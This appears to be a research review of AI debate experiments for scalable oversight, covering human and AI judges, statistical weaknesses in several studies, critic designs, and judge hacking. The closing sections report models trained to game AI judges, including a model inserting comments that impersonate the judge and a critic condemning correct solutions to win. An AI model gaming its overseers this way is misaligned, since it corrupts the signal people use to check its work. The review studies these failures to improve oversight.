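In the results, the 4.7-point gain is the difference in accuracy between sceptics who had a debate and sceptics who had a consultant. It could come from more corrections of wrong initial judgements, fewer reversals of right ones, or both. The abstract describes the gain as debate helping sceptics "who initially misjudge claims move toward accurate views", which sounds like a count of corrections alone.

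### Did mainstream judges really benefit more?

To test whether debate helped one group more than the other, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which models the log of the odds that a judge is right:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·belief + β₂·debate + β₃·(belief × debate) + β₄·experience + u

Here p is the probability that a particular judge is right about a particular claim, and experience is the judge's experience with language models. The term u varies by judge to account for some people being better judges than others, so that several answers from one person are not treated as if they came from several people. The coefficient β₃ measures any extra benefit that mainstream judges get from debate.

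That extra benefit corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.55, meaning that the factor by which debate multiplied the odds of a right answer was about one and a half times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics. But the 95% confidence interval (0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13) includes 1, the value that would mean both groups benefited equally. The data therefore do not establish that mainstream judges gained more, although the abstract presents this as a main finding.

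The claim that debate makes the two groups equally accurate is uncertain for the same reason. The odds ratio in debate is 1.10, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, mainstream judges could be right between about 61% and 79% of the time. The experiment found no clear difference between the groups, but it was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

The statistical model also has no term for the claim. Some claims are easier to judge than others, and GPT-4o may argue some of them unusually well. These differences affect every judge who sees a given claim in the same way, so a thousand judgements on a small set of claims reveal less about other claims than a thousand judgements on a thousand claims would. Allowing for this would probably widen the intervals.

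The separate odds ratios for consultancy and debate, 0.70 and 1.10, are also less comparable than they look, because the consultancy model adjusts for political stance and the debate model adjusts for type of residence. The researchers chose these variables partly through stepwise selection, which adds or drops variables according to how well they fit the data. The combined model avoids this problem, so its estimate of the extra benefit is safer to use.

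### When the consultant agrees with the judge

A judge who already has an opinion may be paired with a consultant who shares it or one who opposes it. Which one they get determines how consultancy can affect their answer and what a debate would change.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argues for | Possible effect of consultancy | What debate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | Makes the judge surer | A case for the wrong answer |
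| Right | The wrong answer | Reversal | A defence of the judge's answer |
| Wrong | The right answer | Correction | A defence of the judge's error |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | Makes the judge surer of an error | A case for the right answer |

Debate should therefore help in the second and fourth cases, but it may do harm in the first and third. A sceptic who is wrong about a claim hears only the truth from an honest consultant, but in a debate also hears good arguments for the mistaken view. An average over all four cases hides these differences.

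It also makes the comparison with consultancy favour debate when judges start out mostly right. Let a be the share of judges who are right at first, and s the share who switch when the consultant disagrees with them. Suppose that nobody switches when the consultant agrees, and that judges find right and wrong consultants equally convincing. Half the judges who were right meet a consultant who is wrong, and half of those who were wrong meet one who is right. The share right at the end is

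a − s·a/2 + s·(1 − a)/2 = a + s·(½ − a)

So consultancy pulls accuracy towards 50%. For example, if 70% of judges start out right, half hear a consultant who disagrees with them, and 40% of that half switch sides, 62% end up right. If only 40% start out right, 44% end up right. A debate that changed nobody's mind would beat consultancy by eight points in the first case and lose by four in the second, without improving anyone's judgement.

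Real judges are more complicated than the formula assumes, and it cannot explain everything in the COVID-19 results. Mainstream judges finished consultancy less accurate than sceptics, but under the formula they would have finished more accurate if they had started out more accurate and switched as readily. The formula still shows why a large gain over consultancy is weak evidence that debate made people more accurate than they were before it. Testing that requires comparing each judge's final answer with their first.

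Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate reduced harmful reversals. This is to be expected, since one debater always defends the judge's first answer. It benefits people who might otherwise rely on a misleading adviser. Correcting people who are already wrong is a different benefit, and it matters most for those who hold false beliefs about vaccines or the climate.

Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, and the researchers describe the judges' changes in confidence as better grounded. Hearing a competent case for each side may make people less sure, which improves calibration if they were overconfident. That is useful, but it can happen without judges getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

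### More evidence, or better scrutiny?

Debate might have helped because the advisers exposed each other's mistakes, or because two advisers brought more relevant facts than one. To see how the advisers argued, the researchers used a list of persuasion strategies that Costello, Pennycook and Rand drew up for conversations about conspiracy theories. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how much the advisers relied on each strategy, and the researchers counted a strategy as present only if both models detected it.

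The most common strategy, presenting conflicting evidence, appeared in about 67% of debates and 43% to 56% of consultancies, depending on the judge's group and whether the consultant was right. Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies was much rarer, at 7% to 8% in debate and 3% or less in consultancy. Attempts to build rapport, tell stories or appeal to psychological needs almost never appeared in either.

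Judges in debates therefore saw contrary evidence more often, which may explain much of debate's advantage. Advisers criticised their opponent's logic too rarely for that to explain a ten-point gain by itself, though presenting evidence against an opponent's claim also rebuts it. The ratings cover only what the advisers wrote, so they can't show what changed judges' minds. GPT-4o was also rating its own arguments, which may have biased the results, and using a second model only partly guards against this.

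Consultants who were right presented conflicting evidence somewhat more often than those who were wrong (52% versus 43% with sceptical judges, and 56% versus 48% with mainstream judges). Those who were wrong urged the judge to think critically more often than those who were right (20% versus 15% with sceptical judges, and 23% versus 15% with mainstream judges). An adviser with less supporting evidence may find it easier to raise doubts than to cite facts. If so, the fact that an adviser urges a judge to question the accepted view is not evidence that the adviser is right.

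The study had no condition in which judges read a separate argument for each answer, so its results don't show how much the advisers' replies to each other contributed.

### How far the result extends

Rahman and colleagues call debate a promising path to "bias-resilient" oversight in contested domains. Their results support the narrower claim that, on two contested topics, people judged more accurately with two opposed AI advisers than with one adviser assigned a side at random. This extends the earlier findings to judges with opinions of their own and to claims that do not depend on a hidden text. Resilience to bias is harder to establish because it depends on how debate affects people who start out wrong, and the estimated gain for sceptics was small.

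The researchers acknowledge that debate may work differently outside a controlled simulation. One likely difference is the alternative to debate, since somebody who asks an AI system about vaccines normally gets the system's best answer, not one assigned by coin toss. If that answer is right more than about 70% of the time, a person who accepts it will do better than the judges in these COVID-19 debates.

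Each judge assessed several claims, so experience with earlier claims may also have influenced the results. A judge who catches one consultant in an obvious falsehood may distrust the next, even when it is right, and a judge who has seen several debates may learn to recognise weak replies. Carro and colleagues avoided this in their later experiment by giving each person only one debate.

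## Debates about unfamiliar science, tested on 507 people

Most people had already heard plenty of arguments about COVID-19 and the climate. Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people have only weak opinions, so they chose little-known scientific and technological developments. They hid no text from the judges. Their paper, which appears at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2026, reports five experiments with 507 people and many more with AI models as judges.

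The researchers' main finding about people was that debate made them more accurate and consultancy did not. There is fairly good evidence that debate improved on people's first answers, but weaker evidence that it improved their accuracy more than consultancy did, because the researchers tested each procedure separately and did not report a direct comparison.

### One hundred pairs of statements

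The researchers picked ten topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, planets around other stars and mirror molecules (mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things). Each topic has two opposing general statements, one true and one false. Each also has ten narrower questions with their own true and false statements, which makes 100 narrower pairs in all. For each of these pairs, the researchers took the true statement from a specialist source such as NASA and wrote a false one of similar length and detail that fitted the false general statement.

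For supersonic aircraft, the general question is whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. One of the narrower questions is about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and later concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement, since there would have been nothing to ban. Across the human experiments, people's first answers to the narrower questions matched their general beliefs 67% of the time.

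Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, writing at the same time with a limit of 100 words per round. Neither was allowed to concede, and each had to base its case on the general statement for its side. In the debate about US policy, the first debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight in 1973. The second debater has to deny that anyone had developed a reliable supersonic airliner, and argues that a government cannot ban something that does not exist.

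### The five experiments

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Participants first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they began with the right or wrong general belief. They then answered a narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the debate or consultancy, they answered again.

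Judges read a finished transcript in the debate experiments, but in consultancy they questioned a single copy of Claude over three rounds. In the fourth and fifth experiments, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question with others before giving a third answer.

About 690 people took part. The researchers dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They also removed some people at random when one general belief was too common in the sample, which left 507. (The groups in their published results add up to 493.)

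| Experiment | People | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

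### Did debate do better than consultancy?

In the main debate experiment, 38 of the 92 judges were right at first and 53 at the end. This rise of 16.3 percentage points was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 41 of the 80 judges were right at first and 39 at the end, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

The two tests do not establish that comparing two positions helps people find errors more than one convincing explanation does. When one group changes significantly and another does not, the difference between the two changes may still be due to chance. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista concluded from these results that comparing positions seems to help more, which may be true.

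Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, calculate how often this reasoning goes wrong. Suppose two treatments work equally well, and a before-and-after test in each group has probability P of detecting the improvement. The probability that exactly one of the two tests comes out significant is

2P(1 − P)

If P is 0.75, this happens in 37.5% of trials, and if P is 0.5, it happens in half of them. Researchers who took it as proof of a difference would then be wrong far more often than the 5% that a proper test allows. Bland and Altman describe a trial of an anti-ageing cream in which wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with a placebo (p = 0.11). The difference between the two was not significant, yet the cream received wide publicity as "proven" to work.

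The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of 520 neuroscience articles that found the mistake in about half of the articles whose designs combined several factors.

The solution is to compare the groups directly. Carro and colleagues did this for two of their debate experiments but report no such test between debate and consultancy with human judges. Their published counts are detailed enough to make the comparison:

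| What is compared | Debate | Consultancy | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from first to final answer | +16.3 points | −2.5 points | 18.8 points | about 2 to 36 |
| Final accuracy | 57.6% | 48.8% | 8.9 points | about −6 to 24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | | | 12 points | about −2 to 27 |

The three results differ because the debate group started ten points lower. Comparing the changes favours debate, because that group had more wrong answers to correct. Comparing final accuracy ignores the group's worse start. Bland and Altman recommend adjusting for the starting level, which gives a difference of about 12 points. Debate probably did better than consultancy, but on these data the two could have been equally good. As in the COVID-19 study, the intervals don't account for differences between questions, so they are probably somewhat too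 narrow.

The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to debate. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, advise researchers to recruit comparison groups at the same time and assign people to them at random. Carro and colleagues report assigning people at random to questions within a topic, but don't report doing so for debate or consultancy. They adjusted the pay during the study, and it averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. If they ran the two experiments at different times, each may have attracted different people.

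Debate judges also had more to read. The two debaters could write 600 words between them, in three turns of 100 words each, while the consultant could write only 300. The earlier hidden-story experiments had doubled the consultant's limit to avoid this imbalance. Any advantage of debate here could come partly from extra facts, but not from judges taking part in the exchange, because only the consultancy judges could ask questions.

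### Corrections and reversals

The counts also show how the two procedures differed. After debate, 19 judges had corrected a wrong answer and 4 had given up a right one. After consultancy, there were 16 corrections and 18 reversals. Dividing these by the number of judges who could have switched in each direction gives the following rates:

| First answer | Switched after debate | Switched after consultancy |
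|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Judges who started out wrong were no more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after a consultancy. The whole advantage of debate came from judges who started out right, who were much less likely to abandon their answer after a debate (second row). That 33-point difference has a 95% interval of about 15 to 51, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Humans did correct their judgements through debate, as the paper's title says, but compared with consultancy, debate mainly protected judgements that were already correct. It seems to have done the same in the COVID-19 experiment.

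The results in the consultancy column are worrying for anyone who relies on a single AI adviser. Claude had almost no truth advantage, as it persuaded people away from right answers about as often as from wrong ones. It was also very persuasive. About 85% of all judges ended up agreeing with it, assuming that about half disagreed with it at the start and that only those judges switched. People could question the consultant but still could not tell when it was defending a falsehood. No group was told Claude's answer without its arguments, so some of this may have been deference.

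When judges heard both sides in a debate, the true side had an advantage. Judges who started out wrong were three times as likely to switch sides as judges who started out right. This fits the claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least for short debates in which one model argues both sides.

### A start below 50%

Only 41% of the debate group were right at first, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that the researchers wrote the false statements to appeal to people with the wrong general belief. Only 9 of the 45 judges with that belief began with the right answer to the narrower question, compared with 29 of the 47 with the right general belief. Luck probably contributed too, since a much higher share of the consultancy group's judges with the wrong general belief (12 of 32) began with the right answer.

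When most judges start out wrong, random switching produces more corrections than reversals, but this can explain only a small part of the gain. The four reversals were 11% of the judges who started out right. Even if all four were random, the same rate among the 54 who started out wrong would account for only about six of the 19 corrections.

A more serious problem is that 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%, so this experiment alone does not establish that people who have read a debate do better than chance.

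Participants in the two discussion experiments read the same kind of debate and answered before any discussion began, so their results can be added. This gives 324 judges, of whom 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. Fifty-eight switched from wrong to right, and 25 from right to wrong. The gain is about 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16, and final accuracy is now clearly above 50%. Separately, the three experiments gave gains of 16.3, 11.0 and 3.8 points, which vary no more than would be expected by chance. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the 16 points in the paper's abstract.

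In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges with the wrong general belief and from 62% to 70% among those with the right one. This doesn't establish that debate helps misinformed people most, because the difference between the gains is not statistically significant and people who start at 20% have more room to improve. Judges with the wrong general belief also finished below 50% in every experiment, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading a debate.

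### A question the debate did not cover

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about US policy, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft were not feasible. Before the debate, 50.6% of them answered the first question correctly, and after it 58.4% answered the second correctly.

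The questions are different and one may be easier than the other, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore tested whether 58.4% was better than guessing, and found that it was not significantly better. Because it was so close to the 57.6% from the main debate experiment, they suggested that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this kind of inference too. A non-significant difference can mean that two results are the same, or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. Here the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points. If the debate had taught people nothing about the second question, they would probably have scored around 50%, about eight points below the main group, a gap well within the interval. A group that answered the second question without reading any debate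 would have been a much clearer test.

If the benefit does carry over, it may be because people learned a fact. Someone who has just read that Concorde carried passengers from 1976 can work out that an accident in 2000 could have involved a commercial flight. That knowledge is useful beyond the original question, but a fact sheet could have taught them the same thing, and they may not have become any better at judging arguments.

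Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They say this may be why people benefited more than AI judges, whose training data probably included most of the relevant facts.

### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

Knowing which human judgements to trust would help people supervise AI. Carro and colleagues combined judges from several debates and measured accuracy at different levels of confidence. Accuracy was 61.3% across all judgements, 74.0% across those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% across those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the judgements had a confidence of at least 85.

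More confident judges were right more often, but confidence predicted accuracy less well than in the hidden-story debates. In those debates, people who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. Here, even the most confident judges were wrong about a quarter of the time. One reason may be that the earlier judges could rely on verified quotations, while these judges had no way to check a debater's facts.

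Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, in which people talked to one AI advocate. Accuracy rose only after debate, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 17 to 10 points in debate but grew from 6 to 25 points in consultancy. These gaps are only a rough guide to calibration. A rating of 0 meant "not at all confident", so a judge who answered 30 was not necessarily claiming a 30% chance of being right.

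People who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than the others, but this difference was not significant.

### Voting

Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes. The researchers tested this with answers they had already collected. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted before and after it.

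With a simple majority vote, the number of groups with the right answer rose from 31 to 45 (43.1% to 62.5%). With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 33 to 47 (45.8% to 65.3%). Both gains, of 14 groups each, are significant (p = 0.028). Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method the researchers tried with people, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups.

These gains look larger than those of single judges mainly because of how voting works. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

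p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second the case where exactly two are. The majority is more accurate than a single judge if p is above one half and less accurate if it is below. The individual judges in these groups improved by 13 points. If they went from, say, 45% to 58%, the formula gives a rise from 42.5% to 61.9% for majority votes, very close to what the researchers found. Voting made the groups slightly worse than single judges before the debate and slightly better after it, which increases the apparent gain.

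Voting helps more when individual judges are good. By the same formula, it raises an accuracy of 88% to 96%, about what pooled votes achieved in the hidden-story debates. But voting can also entrench a shared mistake. After the debate, weighted votes were right in 86% of the groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but in 44% of the groups where most had started with the wrong one. A person supervising an AI system on an open question would not know which kind of group they had.

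### Discussion after the debate

In the fourth experiment, small groups discussed the question in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. One of the researchers served as a neutral coordinator and encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Of the 127 people, six switched to the correct answer and seven switched to the wrong one. An experiment of this size could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points, but probably not one as large as the gain from the debate.

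In the fifth experiment, each person chatted with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite answers. The researchers did not tell participants who or what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, as nine answers changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. This gain could easily be chance.

Confidence rose by about five points during both kinds of discussion. As in consultancy, people became more confident without becoming measurably more accurate. Discussion may have added little because everyone in a group had read the same debate and was not allowed to look anything up, so they had few new facts to share. Discussion might help more if group members had each read different material, but the experiment did not test this.

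### Limits of the task

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the ten fields checked them. In the supersonic example, the true statement is that the American ban constrained an existing market, but by the first debater's own dates, the ban came three years before Concorde began commercial service. The false statement is partly right, because the United States paid for work on a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress stopped the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this history could reasonably choose the answer that the researchers scored as wrong. If many pairs have similar problems, some of the recorded errors and reversals are not really errors.

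The questions were also simple in structure. They were hard because people lacked specialist knowledge, but they did not require a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues chose such questions so that about half the judges would begin with the right belief, but they acknowledge that the results may not apply to the complex work that people most need help supervising.

The researchers also assigned the debaters' positions, which may have helped the true side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had found that AI debaters argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have given the right answer in most cases, so the copy defending the false statement usually had to argue against the answer it would have given. A model that believed the false statement might defend it more effectively. A system that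 could choose which false statement to defend would be an even harder test, because it could look for claims that human judges are especially likely to get wrong.

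## AI models in the judge's place, and debaters trained to win

Most debate experiments have no human judges. People are slow and expensive, so researchers use a weaker AI model as a stand-in for a person supervising a stronger system. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. But the results apply to people only if AI judges respond to debate as people do. They did in the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, where both kinds of judge gained 28 percentage points in accuracy. AI judges resemble human judges much less in experiments where no text is hidden from the judge.

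Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the consultant was randomly assigned a side, though the researchers acknowledge that this is a weak comparison. Compared with a judge who answered the question without a debate, debate had a clear advantage only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On the other questions it helped a little or not at all.

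The team also let the AI system choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted wrong answers much less often, though they also rejected a few more right ones. Kenton and colleagues suspected that tests with AI judges might understate the benefits of debate, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments. They suggested comparing AI judges with human ones.

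### The same debates, judged by people and by AI models

Carro and colleagues made this comparison with their debates on unfamiliar science. The row for people combines their three human experiments on the question debated.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | +3.0 points |
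| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 points |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy (p = 0.044) and Gemma's fall (p < 0.01) are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it did not clearly do better with two advocates than with one.

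One reason, which Carro and colleagues propose, is prior knowledge: the larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had few new facts to give them. A high starting score also leaves more right answers to lose. In the combined human results, 35% of the judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 16% of those who started out right switched to the wrong one. A judge with the same switching rates who started at 85% would finish at

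0.84 × 85% + 0.35 × 15% ≈ 77%

Claude Sonnet 4 finished at 79%, so its fall is not evidence that it weighed the arguments worse than people did. GPT-5.2 did much better than this benchmark. Gemma would have finished at about 70% by the same calculation, but it did far worse. The calculation is rough, because people who knew 85% of the answers would probably be harder to sway than the actual participants.

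### Giving a model human beliefs

Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about each topic, so that they would start with about the same accuracy as people. This lowered the judges' initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. After debate, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, gains close to those of people. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%.

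The averages don't show who improved. In the main human experiment, people with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, while Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold the wrong belief, fell from 13% to 8%. The model was told to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps to the assigned view may just be following the first instruction, in which case its answers are weak evidence of how a person with a real misconception would react.

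In the second study in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman's team had GPT-4o imitate their human judges by giving it the judges' demographics and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates, GPT-4o with these personas was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% before the debates.

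A more accurate judge is not necessarily a better model of a person. When the researchers reran the human sessions with AI judges, GPT-4o with a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66.1% of debates. Two judges who were right 70.1% and 77.3% of the time, and whose errors were unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time anyway:

0.701 × 0.773 + 0.299 × 0.227 ≈ 0.61

Agreement was 67.9% without a persona, so adding beliefs and demographics did not bring the model's verdicts on debates closer to people's. But in consultancy, adding them raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

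Carro and colleagues tentatively propose another possible explanation, that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and small models such as Gemma may have been too weak to follow them. Human judges don't fit this explanation well, because they benefited from debate even though the researchers presume that the gap was widest for them. The researchers did not vary the gap directly, and they accept that people and AI models differ in more than ability.

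Experiments with AI judges can therefore suggest how a debate might fail, but only experiments on people can show whether debate helps or harms human judgement, and by how much.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) reported mostly negative results with AI judges. The debaters wrote their own solutions to programming and logic problems and could take whichever position they liked. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges who saw the proposed solutions without any arguments did as well or better in nearly every condition. The judges' improvement over working alone came from seeing a stronger model's answer.

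The worst failures came when both debaters were wrong. On programming problems, one judge reached the right verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing two separate consultants. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and assumed one of them must be right. Experiments with human judges almost always include one correct side, so they cannot show whether people make the same mistake.

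In May the researchers had more success with a different design. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

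They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each verdict ("correct" and "incorrect"), F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
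|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

(The last column covers a reviewed sample of correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.)

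Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition was met in the two pairings without a gain, so we can't tell from five pairings which one matters more. Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairings with a gain, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read a full debate or only the critic's opening statement.

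*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June follow-up by the same researchers, weakens the claim that good judges verify. It compares cases in which the critic was right with cases in which it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The cases with a wrong critic were probably harder, but the researchers suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, much of the gain comes from deferring to a better-informed critic.

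The follow-up also added mathematics, where whether debate appears to help depends on the comparison. With the gpt-oss models, judges scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when they saw only the solution. The consultant's explanations lowered the judges' scores, and adding a critic reversed almost all of that drop but brought no further gain.

Julian Michael, who had led the study with human debaters, objected in the comments that a setup in which the critic is free to agree is a "scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues conceded the first point. On the second, they calculated that a difference in guessing habits would account for about one point of the 14-point gain on code. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by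 7.6 points on code and about 11 points on logic.

People might well benefit from a critic too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. All the judges in this design were AI models, so it is still unknown whether people using it would check a critic's objections or simply adopt them.

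### How training can exploit a judge

Irving and colleagues had proposed training debaters to win, but none of the experiments so far did so. In such training, a model tries several responses to a problem, the judge scores them, and the model learns to give more responses like the high-scoring ones. If the judge reliably favours true answers, the model becomes more truthful. But if the judge also favours long answers or a confident tone, training will reinforce those as well. Researchers call this judge hacking. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* had already raised the possibility in 2019 that a debater finds a "bug" in the human judge.

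Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the problem without debate. Wang trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them when a fixed AI judge marked their answers correct. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers to new problems that the judge approved rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 9%. Larger judges were harder to fool, but even the best one in the main experiment came to accept about half of all wrong answers. In one of these, the model was adding up three people's drawings and made no mistake until the last step, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

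An opponent who points out such mistakes should make them less useful for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training could work this way. The researchers trained models to debate copies of themselves about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see, and the AI judge became more accurate. Earlier attempts had failed to achieve this.

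The opponent can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The solutions improved, and with a weak judge they improved more than without a critic. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single training run for each condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

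### Debate as protection against judge hacking

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model (called Alice) wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and Alice and Bob each received a reward equal to their share of the votes.

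The training never used the correct answers, but the researchers did, to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects.

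In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily, as Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. Alice had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the correlation held steady for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

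| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The absolute gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without an answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and when to stop training.

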